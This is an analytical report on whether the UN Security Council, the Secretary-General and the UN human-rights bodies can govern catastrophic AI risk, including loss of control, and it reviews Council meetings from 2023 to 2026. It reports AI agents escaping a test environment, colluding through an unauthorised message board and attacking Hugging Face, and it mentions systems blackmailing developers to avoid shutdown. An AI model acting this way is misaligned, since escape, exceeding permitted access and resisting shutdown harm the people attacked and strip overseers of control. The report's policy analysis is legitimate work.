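# The UN Security Council and the Secretary-General as venues for catastrophic AI risk

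## What are these UN bodies, and which AI risks are at issue?

The United Nations Security Council is the UN organ with primary responsibility for international peace and security, and its decisions can bind every member state. The Secretary-General, currently António Guterres, heads the UN's staff and acts as its chief diplomat. The Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023. In September 2026 it held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including the risk that people lose control of them, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a commentary from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. Earlier that month, Guterres named runaway AI as one of "three existential threats", alongside the climate crisis and deepening inequalities.

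The UN's human-rights system includes the Human Rights Council, its independent experts, the committees that monitor treaties, and the Office of the High Commissioner for Human Rights. It already deals with matters such as biased algorithms and AI surveillance, but it does not provide an institutional home for loss-of-control risk. The central question is whether the UN's peace-and-security side, meaning the Security Council and the Secretary-General in his dealings with it, can provide one.

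### How the Security Council decides

The Security Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Under Article 24 of the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, all UN member states give the Council its responsibility for peace and security and agree that it acts on their behalf.

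Article 27 gives each member one vote and requires nine votes in favour for a decision. Except on procedural matters, those nine must include "the concurring votes of the permanent members", so any one of the five can veto a text that the other fourteen support. In practice, a permanent member can abstain and let a text pass, as the United Nations' *Vote and Majority Required* explains, although the wording seems to require all five to vote in favour. *The Procedure of the UN Security Council*, the companion website to a handbook by Loraine Sievers and Sam Daws, discusses a rare case in which four permanent members abstained and only one voted in favour: Resolution 2504 of January 2020, on aid deliveries into Syria. A resolution on AI could therefore pass with the United States and China abstaining, but not if either voted against it.

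The threat of a veto from a permanent member also often leads sponsors to hold back a draft, and Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Working Methods* notes that this is hard to document. A subject may therefore have no recorded vetoes because such threats kept sponsors from putting drafts forward.

The Council's presidency rotates monthly among its members, and by custom the president can add a theme of its choice to the programme. Britain did this with AI in July 2023 and France in September 2026. Holding a meeting is a procedural decision, which needs nine votes and which permanent members cannot veto, according to Security Council Report. This partly explains how AI reached the Council while its members still disagreed widely about what, if anything, the Council should do about it. AI's place on the programme is also fragile, because the next president has no duty to keep it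 there.

The Council's work on a subject can take several forms, and they differ a good deal in weight:

| Form | What it takes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting | Usually no vote; nine votes and no veto if a member objects | Puts positions on record and commits nobody |
| Presidential statement | Agreement of all fifteen members | Sets out a common position; as a rule not binding |
| Resolution that recommends | Nine votes and no permanent member against | Urges or requests; states may decline |
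| Binding decision | The same vote, with wording that imposes a duty | All UN members must carry it out under Article 25 |

States outside the Council may speak at its open debates. Council members can also convene an Arria-formula meeting, which is informal and produces no official record or decision.

Lawyers would dispute the second row of the table. CFR Education's teaching resource *Boko Haram in Nigeria in 2017 (UNSC)* gives the usual account, that presidential statements are not legally binding. In *Understanding Notes by the President as "decisions" of the Security Council* (2019), Sievers and Daws note that the Charter never uses the word "resolution", only "decisions". They argue that the Council can therefore publish a decision in any format, and that its force depends on its content. They apply the same reasoning in The Procedure of the UN Security Council's *Presidential statements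 adopted in 2015 which contain mandatory language*. Presidential statements normally contain no orders, so calling them non-binding is normally right, but because of their content rather than their format.

Conversely, a resolution may contain only recommendations. Sievers and Daws still count it as a decision, but a decision to recommend. Someone who heard that the Council had "passed a resolution on AI" would need to check its verbs to know whether it did more than recommend. The Council usually uses its strongest verbs after finding, under Article 39 of the Charter, that a threat to the peace exists.

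### The General Assembly and the Secretary-General

All 193 member states sit in the General Assembly, with one vote each and no veto. The Assembly may discuss anything within the scope of the Charter and make recommendations to states or to the Council. Its recommendations do not bind states, and those on peace and security need a two-thirds majority. The Charter gives the Council precedence on security. Article 11 requires the Assembly to refer to the Council any question of peace and security on which "action is necessary", and Article 12 bars it from making recommendations on a dispute or situation that the Council is handling unless the Council asks for them.

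The Assembly cannot bind states, but it has more power over the UN's own affairs. It approves the budget and can create new bodies. In 2025 it created two standing bodies for AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has forty experts, and UN News (2026) describes its role as scientific rather than regulatory. The Dialogue is a forum for governments and other participants.

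The Secretary-General has two conflicting roles. Article 97 makes him the UN's "chief administrative officer", who heads the Secretariat, runs its staff and carries out what the other organs ask of him. He is also a political actor who speaks publicly for the organisation, uses his "good offices" (quiet or open diplomacy to keep disputes from spreading), and may under Article 99 bring threats to the Council's attention on his own initiative. Chesterman, in *Introduction* (2017), called the job's formal responsibilities "few and ambiguous" and described the tension as a choice between being a secretary and being a general. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, thinks the Secretary-General more often acts as a secretary.

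The reason is that the Secretary-General depends on governments, though he may not take instructions from them. The Assembly appoints him on the Council's recommendation, which a permanent member can veto, and he relies on states for money and legitimacy. The United Nations itself says the Secretary-General must heed member states and sometimes contradict them. Guterres has contradicted the United States on AI. He has long argued for global governance of the technology, while President Trump told the Assembly in September 2026 that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" it, as The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings* reported.

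### Misuse, loss of control and military AI

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that advanced AI causes harm on a scale that threatens very large numbers of people or all of humanity. Fraud, fake videos and lost jobs mostly don't meet this definition, though diplomats spend much of their AI discussions on them. Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe in two main ways.

One risk is misuse, where people deliberately use AI to do harm. The clearest example is a small group using an AI model to help make a biological weapon. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the Council in 2023 that a system that helps scientists understand biology can also help someone build such a weapon, according to the United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than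 100 independent experts, reports that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build one. It is unclear how much the difficulty of getting materials still holds novices back.

The other route is loss of control, where AI systems act against the intentions of their developers or operators and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. In a small-scale example from July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke out of its test environment, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Center on International Cooperation describes the episode, citing a brief by the UN's Scientific Panel. Hugging Face defended itself, and the harm was far from catastrophic.

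Whether that episode counts as loss of control depends on the definition, and *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common, clear one in the literature. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers risks from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The July agents arguably met that definition while the attack lasted. They did not meet the stricter one in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which requires that systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the stricter definition to reserve emergency planning for catastrophic cases. An international body that used the broader definition would have to concern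 itself with every badly behaved agent, while one that waited for the stricter definition to be met could do little by the time it acted.

Experts also disagree about how likely the severe version is. Some experts cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* think human extinction is plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch them first. The report gives three conditions for such a scenario: systems able to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability harmfully, and a setting that gives them the opportunity. It judged, from evidence published before December 2025, that current systems lacked the necessary abilities. The July attack makes that judgement look dated but does not refute it, since the agents escaped a test but were caught, which is still far from being impossible to stop. Yoshua Bengio,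 the computer scientist who co-chairs the Scientific Panel, said in a United Nations (2026) release that science cannot at present guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users". His statement covers both routes but does not estimate how likely such harm is.

Misuse and loss of control can overlap. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that loss of control could follow from a human decision to release a highly autonomous system. The distinction still matters for the Security Council, which usually deals with states and armed groups that have done something. Misuse involves a culprit of that kind, but loss of control may involve only a company that made a mistake and the government that hosts it.

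Military AI is a separate issue. It means the use of AI by armed forces in weapons, targeting, intelligence or command, such as a drone that picks and attacks a target without a person's approval. The objections to such a drone concern the laws of war, accountability and escalation, and they apply even when it does exactly what its commander wants.

UN debates often mix these risks together. At the 2023 meeting, Clark spoke about misuse and unpredictable systems, and many Council members replied by insisting on human decision-making in autonomous weapons. Ecuador's speaker warned of the "robotization of conflict". Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences covered AI weapons, nuclear launch decisions and human extinction through superintelligence in one briefing. Speakers also use the phrase "meaningful human control" for different risks. Brazil's representative used it in 2023 to talk about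 weapons. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called in September 2026 for keeping advanced AI in general under meaningful human control.

There is a tactical reason to blur loss of control with military AI, since war is plainly the Council's business. Before the 2026 meeting, a European diplomat told Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that AI losing control fell "squarely within the Security Council's mandate", and that the key question was whether algorithms interacting with each other could trigger a war. That could happen, and it would be a loss of control over military systems. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face came out of a company's test, with no army involved, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would not have covered them.

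### What an institutional home would have to do

"Institutional home" is a loose phrase, and a yearly debate could pass for one. For loss-of-control risk, a home worth the name would have to perform five functions:

1. Gather evidence. Developers know far more about their systems than governments do, and they keep much of it to themselves. Bengio asked the Council in September 2026 for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared mechanism for reporting them.
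2. Raise an alarm. Somebody with standing has to be able to tell governments that a particular danger is serious, and to do it fast enough for them to act.
3. Set rules. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the same meeting for common standards for testing models and a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, as Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reported.
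4. Check compliance. A state that suspects its rival of cheating has little reason to hold back itself. Amodei's list included stronger verification.
5. Respond to an emergency. If a system is already loose, governments have to trace it, contain it and warn each other across borders. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for emergency response mechanisms.

The United States disputes that most of this is international work. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand", according to The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. He wanted bodies like the Council to stick to sharing best practices so that countries can build capacity at home. The objection has some merit, since international coordination limits sovereignty and can take years, as the *International AI Safety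 Report 2026* acknowledges. But national capacity may not be enough because, according to the same report, a system that a company builds in one country can do harm in another, and firms can move to wherever the rules are weakest.

No single body has to perform all five functions. For example, a scientific panel could supply the evidence and the Council could issue the orders. This works only if the evidence reaches the people with the power to act while they can still use it, and that time may be short because the best AI systems improve from month to month.

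## What can the UN human-rights machinery do about loss of control?

In September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, warned governments that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence and asked them to agree on limits. His warning is some evidence against the claim that the UN's human-rights system has no place for loss-of-control risk. But the High Commissioner can warn about many things he has no power to stop, so what the system can do about this risk depends on which tools it has and how far they reach.

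### The tools and who can use them

The General Assembly elects the Human Rights Council's 47 member states, none of which has a veto. The Council meets for three regular sessions a year, and a third of its members can call a special session in between. It has held special sessions on particular countries and on general crises, such as food prices in 2008 and the financial crisis in 2009. It could also hold one on a serious AI accident.

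The Council also appoints unpaid independent experts, most of them called special rapporteurs, who each follow one subject or country. Committees known as treaty bodies monitor compliance with treaties. The most relevant here is the Human Rights Committee, which is separate from the Council despite the similar name. Its eighteen members monitor compliance with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

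| Tool | Who can start it | What it produces | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Council resolution | States that sponsor a draft; a majority of the members voting passes it | Recommendations, debates, requests for reports, new experts or investigators | No |
| Independent expert's letter or report | The expert, often after a tip from a victim or campaign group | Questions and appeals to governments or companies; public reports | No |
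| Treaty-body review | The committee, on a timetable | Criticism of one state's record, with recommendations | The treaty binds the state; the recommendations do not |
| Individual complaint | A person who claims to be a victim, if the state has accepted the procedure | A finding on whether the state broke the treaty | The committee expects compliance but cannot enforce it |
| High Commissioner's report | The Council, by asking for one, or the High Commissioner | Analysis and recommendations | No |

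These tools can't bind every state the way a Security Council order can, but they can put a subject on the agenda. In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked states to halt work on lethal autonomous robots, and later that year the parties to a treaty on conventional weapons agreed to start talks about them. The precedent is mixed, since Türk was still calling for a ban on such weapons thirteen years later.

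### From biased algorithms to escaped agents

Until recently these bodies treated AI mainly as a problem of privacy, discrimination and surveillance. The best-known example is still the 2021 report (A/HRC/48/31) by Michelle Bachelet, Türk's predecessor. She asked states for moratoriums on the sale and use of AI systems until adequate safeguards were in place, and for a ban on applications that cannot comply with human-rights law, according to UN News' *Urgent action needed over artificial intelligence risks to human rights* (2021). The report concentrated on systems that pose serious risks to rights. JURIST's *UN rights chief calls for safeguards on artificial intelligence* (2021) summarizes the report's concerns about AI-driven decisions and about governments and businesses that adopt AI without proper checks.

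A moratorium on sale and use would not cover an important part of loss-of-control risk, because AI agents can escape while their developer is still testing them, as they did in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

The Human Rights Council followed in July 2023 with a resolution calling for transparent AI systems and careful handling of the data that goes into them. It passed by consensus, but China and India dissociated themselves from it, according to *Съветът на ООН по правата на човека иска защитни мерки* in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. That same month, Guterres told the Security Council that the High Commissioner was alarmed about AI because of bias, discrimination and authoritarian surveillance, according to the United Nations.

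Türk's own statements stayed close to this list for some time. In a July 2025 speech published on ReliefWeb, he discussed disinformation, data protection, algorithmic bias and hate speech. That November he warned that AI without safeguards could become "a modern-day Frankenstein's monster", but the threats he named were to privacy, political participation, free expression and work rather than loss of control, as SpaceDaily reported. At a summit in India in February 2026, he again spoke about inequality and bias, according to Sharma (2026), in *UN rights chief*. A report from his office in June broadened the legal analysis. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, it set out what states owe people throughout the life of an AI system, so it covers development as well as sale and use.

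Since September, at least one part of the UN human-rights machinery has addressed loss of control directly. In *HRC63*, his opening statement to the Human Rights Council's 63rd session, Türk (2026) said he shared the concern of industry insiders that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity. He said that a system that escapes its test environment, or blackmails its developers so that they won't turn it off, "is AI that is too powerful". According to Global Issues' *AI* (2026), he also raised the prospect of systems that their developers could no longer control.

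He went into much more detail a week later, in an open letter to states and AI companies. The Tribune's *At a watershed moment for AI* gives the fullest account. Türk asked companies to strengthen automated monitoring of their models and to share lessons from safety incidents. He also wanted them to limit recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to build more capable AI, until researchers have found out how to make it safe. From the states that host these companies he wanted:

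- independent checks of what AI agents can do, with access to models, documentation and test environments;
- compulsory reporting of serious incidents, in testing as well as after release;
- an independent body with the authority to investigate such incidents immediately.

He added that AI systems should have no legal personality and that identifiable humans must answer for what agents do. El Balad's *مفوض الأمم المتحدة لحقوق الإنسان يطالب بإجراءات عاجلة لضبط الذكاء الاصطناعي* also reports that he called for clear legal liability when AI causes harm, and warned that failures could cut whole communities off from clean water and heating or weaken the safeguards against launching weapons of mass destruction. These proposals concern catastrophic risk, and several resemble what AI companies asked of the Security Council later that month.

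The Human Rights Council has not gone nearly as far. Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026) reported that countries brought competing proposals on AI to the September session. The Council adopted by consensus the one from a group led by Egypt and Bangladesh. According to El Balad's *مصر تقود مبادرة لاعتماد أول قرار بمجلس حقوق الإنسان حول الذكاء الاصطناعي*, the resolution gives priority to the right to development, decent work, cultural and linguistic diversity, and technical help for developing countries. Its practical steps are a discussion in the Council and a report on that discussion. It was one of 38 resolutions and decisions from the session, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam actively contributes to UN Human Rights Council’s 63rd session* (2026). The resolution reflects the priorities of the governments that can pass a text by consensus, which mostly want a share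 of AI's benefits.

Some rights advocates also distrust the focus on existential risk. Access Now's *UN Global Digital Compact* describes the growing influence of groups concerned with AI's existential risks as a threat to human-rights-based governance. The worry is reasonable if talk of extinction draws attention away from people already harmed by algorithms. Türk tried to avoid choosing between existential risks and present harms by raising both in one letter, and he argued that governments should judge AI's risks primarily by its impact on human rights, according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026).

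### The argument from the right to life

UN human-rights bodies may not need a new mandate to address loss of control, because the right to life arguably covers it already. Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has more than 170 states parties, protects that right. The Human Rights Committee interpreted the article in General Comment 36 in 2018.

On that reading, states have to protect people from "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, and a state can be in breach even if nobody has died. The duty covers threats from private persons and companies, so a government can't excuse itself by saying that a private laboratory built the dangerous system. It also covers activities on a state's territory, including corporate ones, that have a direct and reasonably foreseeable impact on the lives of people abroad. Developing AI agents that could attack hospitals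 or power grids in another country fits that description quite well. The Committee also tells states to make contingency plans, where necessary, for man-made disasters, including massive cyberattacks that disrupt essential services.

Together, these duties mean that a government may be breaking the covenant now, before any catastrophe, if it hosts a frontier developer and ignores how the company tests and contains its models. No other part of existing international law comes as close to covering loss of control. However, when the Committee discusses AI in General Comment 36, it has autonomous weapons in mind, not this risk. It thinks states should not develop these weapons and put them into operation unless their use conforms with the right to life.

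The strength of the argument depends largely on what counts as "foreseeable". The July attack helps, since governments can no longer say that escaped agents are only a theory, and Türk warned states of the danger in his letter. But the Committee has been strict about distant threats. In 2022 it decided a complaint against Australia by people from the Torres Strait Islands, whose homes face rising seas. It found violations of their rights to home, family life and culture, but not of their right to life, partly because Australia still had time to act in the ten to fifteen years before the islands might become uninhabitable. A cyberattack by runaway agents on essential services would probably count as foreseeable today. That would be harder to argue for human extinction while experts disagree about whether AI systems will ever be able to cause it.

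The duty also requires states to take only reasonable measures that do not place disproportionate burdens on them. This makes it a much stronger basis for compulsory testing and incident reports than for a halt to development.

General Comment 36 is an interpretation that governments can reject, although the International Court of Justice said in 2010 that it gives "great weight" to the Committee's views on the covenant. The two states that matter most also have ways to avoid the duty it describes. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it. The United States is a party but has long maintained that the covenant protects only people who are both on its territory and under its jurisdiction, which would remove most of the duty towards people abroad. Lawyers could try a parallel argument against China based on the right to health, because China has ratified the separate covenant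 on economic and social rights. This argument would be weaker, since that covenant's committee has no equivalent text on foreseeable threats to life.

### How the machinery does on the five functions

The UN human-rights machinery is good at raising an alarm and can help set rules. It has little to offer on evidence or compliance, and almost nothing in an emergency.

The UN human-rights machinery is good at raising the alarm. High Commissioner Volker Türk spoke within two months of the attack on Hugging Face, without needing a vote. Independent experts can write to a government or a company even faster. But neither he nor the experts can make anyone answer, and he briefs the Security Council only when its members invite him.

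**The UN human-rights machinery has some ability to set rules for AI.** Its committees can explain what existing duties mean for AI, and the Human Rights Council can endorse standards. But human-rights treaties put duties on states, so they bind AI developers only if the developers' own governments pass laws. Under the Council's 2011 Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies themselves should look for and prevent harm to people, but they have no legal duty to do so. The Council set up a group in 2014 to draft a binding treaty on business and human rights, but a decade of talks did not produce a final text. The United States also ended its participation in the Council in February 2025.

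The UN human-rights system is weak at gathering evidence of loss of control. Its experts and committees rely on what governments, campaigners and victims send them. That works tolerably for discrimination, because a person at least knows that an employer or a benefits office turned her down. But when a model tries to get out of a test, its developer may be the only one who knows. Türk asked for verifiers with access to models and test environments because nobody in the system has a right to that access.

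The UN human-rights machinery is weak at securing compliance. The Human Rights Committee reviewed the United States in 2014 and next in 2023, a gap longer than commercial chatbots have existed. Individuals can't bring complaints to the Committee against the United States or China, because neither has accepted its complaints procedure. Where a state has accepted it, the person complaining must normally show that she is a victim, which is hard when the danger threatens everyone. In 1995 residents of French Polynesia complained to the Committee about France's nuclear tests in the Pacific. The Committee dismissed the case the next year because the residents had not shown that they qualified as victims of the tests, and by then France had finished testing. Türk also told the Council that chronic underfunding and a cash crisis now endanger the treaty bodies' work.

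The UN human-rights machinery can do almost nothing in an emergency. A committee that has received a complaint can ask a state for interim measures, such as not executing a prisoner while the case is open. The Human Rights Committee considers that a state violates its obligations if it ignores such a request, but the committee can't enforce the request or make one to a state outside the complaints procedure. No committee can order a company to shut down a model or a government to cut off a data centre. The investigating body in Türk's letter would have to be a new one. According to The Tribune, he singled out the General Assembly's Global Dialogue as the vital forum for international cooperation.

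## What did the Council say about AI at its meetings from 2023 to 2025?

The Security Council held three formal meetings on AI between July 2023 and September 2025 and adopted no resolution or presidential statement on AI governance at any of them. At two of the meetings, an invited scientist warned that AI could put humanity as a whole at risk. Most governments spoke instead about weapons, disinformation, peacekeeping and poor countries' access to the technology. Those that mentioned loss of control over AI usually gave it a sentence or two.

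### The British meeting, July 2023

Britain made a briefing on AI one of the signature events of its Council presidency, according to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It announced the briefing, on AI's "opportunities and risks", in a letter to the Secretary-General and attached a note to guide the discussion (UN Security Council, *Letter dated 14 July 2023 from the Permanent Representative*, 2023). James Cleverly, then foreign secretary, chaired the meeting on 18 July 2023. He told members that AI would affect the Council's work because it could upset deterrence, spread disinformation faster and help states or armed groups get weapons of mass destruction. He also announced that Britain would host the first major summit on AI safety that autumn.

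Jack Clark of Anthropic was the first outside expert to speak. According to the official record, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), he said that developing AI was like building engines without understanding the science of combustion, and that a system might show subtle problems after its release that its developers had missed. The case for worrying about loss of control starts from the same unpredictability, because developers who can't predict what a system will do can't be sure that it will let them correct it. Clark himself didn't mention extinction or systems that resist correction. He said that nobody had standards or even best practices for testing the most capable systems, so companies knew more than the governments that were supposed to hold them accountable. He thought regulation had to start with the ability to test, and that grand policies without measurement would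 fail.

Yi Zeng went much further, saying that both near-term and long-term AI carry a risk of human extinction. He argued that in the near term, people have no protection against AI that exploits human weaknesses. In the long term, he said, nobody has given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect humankind, and finding a solution may take decades. In the same speech he said that existing AI only processes information and understands nothing. This is compatible with his warning about extinction, since a system can cause deaths without understanding them, but Zeng did not explain how such a limited system could wipe out humanity. His long-term argument is easier to follow, though it depends on somebody building a superintelligence.

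Zeng also proposed that the Council set up its own working group on AI for peace and security, to study near-term and long-term problems and help members with their decisions. He expected experts who looked at the science to reach agreement more easily. The group would have given the Council its own source of evidence, which is one of the things an institutional home for loss-of-control risk would need, but the Council did not create it. The General Assembly set up the Scientific Panel two years later, but that panel serves all member states and does not work for the Council.

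Among the governments, Mozambique came closest to answering Zeng. Its deputy foreign minister said that some models had shown capabilities beyond their creators' understanding and control. He wanted states to negotiate a treaty to govern and monitor AI if credible evidence emerged that it posed an existential risk. The United Nations press summary left out the "if" and wrongly reported that he had noted "credible evidence" of a real risk.

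China said AI should not become a "runaway horse", according to Global News' *UN Security Council holds 1st meeting on AI* (2023). But China's ambassador singled out misuse by terrorists and extremists as a significant threat to peace.

Most of the remaining speakers talked about other subjects. Malta wanted a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, and Albania complained about countries using digital technology to interfere in others' elections and politics. Ghana praised the UN mission in Libya for using AI to find out how Libyans reacted to policies. Switzerland described a prototype that would help the UN's crisis centre analyse information, and Japan suggested using AI to monitor sanctions. The United Arab Emirates warned that rigid rules could hold back innovation in emerging economies. Peacekeeping tools were probably popular because members can support them without agreeing on how dangerous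 AI is.

### The American meeting, December 2024

The United States called the second meeting, which Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired on 19 December 2024. He wanted to build on the voluntary commitments the United States had collected from companies and governments, and he argued for "rules of the road" to reduce AI's risks while preserving its benefits. The risks he listed were cyberattacks, surveillance by repressive governments, manipulation of public opinion and wars started by malfunctioning weapons.

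His two briefers were far more optimistic than Zeng. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said there was no evidence that current AI posed any existential risk, according to the official record of the UN Security Council's *9821st meeting* (2024). He said these systems did not understand the physical world, had no persistent memory and could not really reason or plan. He expected AI to surpass human intelligence eventually, probably within a decade or two, but said that such systems would do what people asked and remain under control, because guardrails would shape their behaviour as unbreakable laws would shape ours.

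The first part of this now looks doubtful, because systems that cannot plan would be unlikely to carry out a coordinated attack like the one OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face in July 2026. The second part is a forecast, and LeCun told the Council what guardrails would do without explaining how anyone would build them. He also had an interest in the outcome. Meta was giving away its AI models, and he asked governments to ensure that regulation did not hinder such models.

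Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, asked for public investment in AI and an international research institute that would also set norms for the technology. She named algorithmic bias, disinformation and misuse of autonomous systems as known risks, and said researchers still understood little about their scale. Neither briefer suggested that the Council prepare for AI systems that people could not stop.

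By then, the members were speaking largely about other matters. All fifteen spoke about military AI, and twelve raised the gap between countries with the technology and those without it. Slovenia cited reports that AI was helping to pick targets in densely populated parts of Gaza. Sierra Leone feared that disinformation could destabilise African countries with weak digital infrastructure. Britain said it was writing a paper on AI in peacekeeping at the request of the UN's peace operations department.

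Only South Korea described AI outside human control as a security threat separate from misuse by people. After speaking mostly about summits and principles for military AI, its ambassador said that future dangers could come "not only from humans abusing AI" but also from AI that had escaped human control. He proposed "borderless cooperation" but did not say what the Council should contribute.

### The South Korean debate, September 2025

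Nine months later South Korea held the Council presidency. Its president, Lee Jae-myung, chaired an open debate on AI on 24 September, during the week when world leaders come to New York for the General Assembly. In a concept paper circulated beforehand (S/2025/593), South Korea asked what role the Council might have. All fifteen members and eleven other states spoke on the first day, and Lee postponed the remaining speeches until the next afternoon.

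Yoshua Bengio gave the fullest account of loss of control that the Council had heard. The UN's automatic transcript, the UN Security Council's *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), shows an argument in three steps:

1. AI has become more capable faster than even experts expected. If the trend continues, some systems could surpass most people at most mental tasks in five to ten years, and companies that use AI to do AI research might speed this up further.
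2. Scientists don't know how to design systems that will always follow instructions and never harm people.
3. If systems pass human ability before anyone solves that problem, they could end up operating "irreversibly outside of anyone's control".

He said that governments should plan for this even if the probability was small, without saying that it was likely. Planning for a catastrophe on those terms is sensible, but the argument depends heavily on the trend in its first step. The harms he mentioned from existing systems, such as chatbots that had endangered people in mental-health crises, were much smaller than the one he feared.

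Bengio called for more research into safe AI and for international "red lines" that no developer may cross. He and about 200 other people, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates, had endorsed the idea of red lines that week. He also called for technology to verify agreements, as states have done for nuclear weapons. He addressed these requests to governments in general and did not ask the Council for a resolution or a new body.

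The second briefer, Yejin Choi of Stanford University, talked mainly about who gets to build and use AI. A handful of companies in a few countries make the most advanced models, and she wanted researchers to develop smaller systems that need less data and computing power. She also asked for shared public infrastructure and for models that work well in more languages.

Many of the states that spoke said more about her subject than about his. Algeria's foreign minister said that Africa has 18 per cent of the world's people but only 1 per cent of its capacity to store and process data, and Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism", according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. Much of the rest of the discussion was about war. Pakistan's defence minister said that autonomous munitions were used in its recent conflict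 with India, and that AI leaves leaders less time to stop an escalation.

Lee himself raised loss of control. He borrowed the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's comparison of AI to a cute tiger cub, which could grow into a predator or a companion. But the harms he described if AI escaped human control were disinformation, terrorism and cyberattacks. People do all of these things with AI that works as they intend, so even his examples of loss of control describe misuse.

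Some governments brought specific ideas for the Council:

- Slovenia wanted the Secretary-General to brief the Council regularly on AI developments that affect peace and security.
- Somalia asked the Council to support regular monitoring of new AI threats and investment in early warning.
- Morocco suggested an approach like that of Resolution 1540, the Council's 2004 decision requiring states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other non-state actors. It would cover AI capabilities that could fall into such hands.

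Slovenia's idea of regular briefings was the most useful for addressing loss of control. It needed no agreement on how serious the risk was, and it would have let the Council hear about near misses before they became emergencies. Morocco's proposal for a rule to keep powerful AI away from terrorists was legally more ambitious, but it addressed misuse and would not have helped if a legitimate company lost control of its own system. The Council adopted none of the three proposals at the debate.

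### What members did agree on

Council members also discussed AI in informal Arria-formula meetings. Albania and the United Arab Emirates held one in December 2023 on AI's effect on hate speech and disinformation. Switzerland held another in May 2024 to show how AI could help peace operations. In April 2025 Greece, France and South Korea held a third, on using safe and trustworthy AI to maintain peace.

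At the April meeting, most participants wanted the Council to stay involved, according to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). One member pointed out that some of the Council's committees already review new technologies from time to time and suggested that the whole Council could do the same. This proposal was similar to Zeng's working group but more modest, and the September debate led to neither.

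The closest the Council came to an agreed text on AI was a presidential statement of October 2024 (S/PRST/2024/6), which Switzerland drafted for a meeting on scientific developments. In it, all fifteen members, including Russia and the United States, committed the Council to considering scientific advances more systematically, especially those that affect peace and security. The statement covers science and technology in general and contains no rules for AI developers or governments. However, a member that wants to bring the Council evidence about a new danger from AI can cite this commitment.

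Over the same period the General Assembly adopted much more on AI. In 2024 it adopted by consensus a resolution introduced by the United States on safe and trustworthy AI and one introduced by China on helping countries build AI capacity. It added a resolution on military AI that December and settled the terms of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025. Governments could therefore agree on texts about AI, at least non-binding ones. They found it harder to agree on whether the Security Council should help govern AI.

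### Where the permanent members stood

The five states with a veto gave quite different answers, and two of them changed their tone considerably between 2023 and 2025.

| Member | July 2023 | December 2024 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | The UN should coordinate work on principles for AI | The UN should be the main channel for governing AI | The Council has an indispensable role |
| France | AI can help peacekeepers; autonomous weapons need a legal framework | The Council should consider AI within its existing work | The Council has a specific role, in step with other UN bodies |
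| Russia | The Council should not duplicate work on autonomous weapons | The Council is the wrong platform for AI | Council discussions of AI face clear limits |
| United Kingdom | Governments urgently need to shape global rules | AI brings risks of escalation but also helps peacekeeping | Superintelligence is on the horizon; societies need resilience |
| United States | States should endorse a declaration on responsible military AI | Council members should help set and eventually enforce norms | No centralised international control of AI |

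The United States changed its position most. In 2023 its diplomat warned about disinformation, cyberattacks and the use of AI for censorship and repression. Secretary of State Blinken went further in 2024, a month before the Biden administration left office. He said that the Council had adapted to terrorism and the spread of nuclear weapons and now had to "help set, update and eventually enforce international norms on AI". That would be a substantial role, although the norms he described dealt mostly with misuse.

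In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, speaking for the Trump administration, told the Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to "assert centralized control" over AI. He called "so-called 'existential risks'" an ideological fixation that endangered progress. He argued that heavy regulation concentrates power and makes it more likely that someone will use AI for tyranny. That is a real danger, and Bengio had put concentration of power first among the risks he described. But the argument doesn't address Bengio's other point, that developers cannot yet guarantee control of the systems they build. A government can oppose a world regulator and still want to know whether a laboratory in another country has lost control of an AI system.

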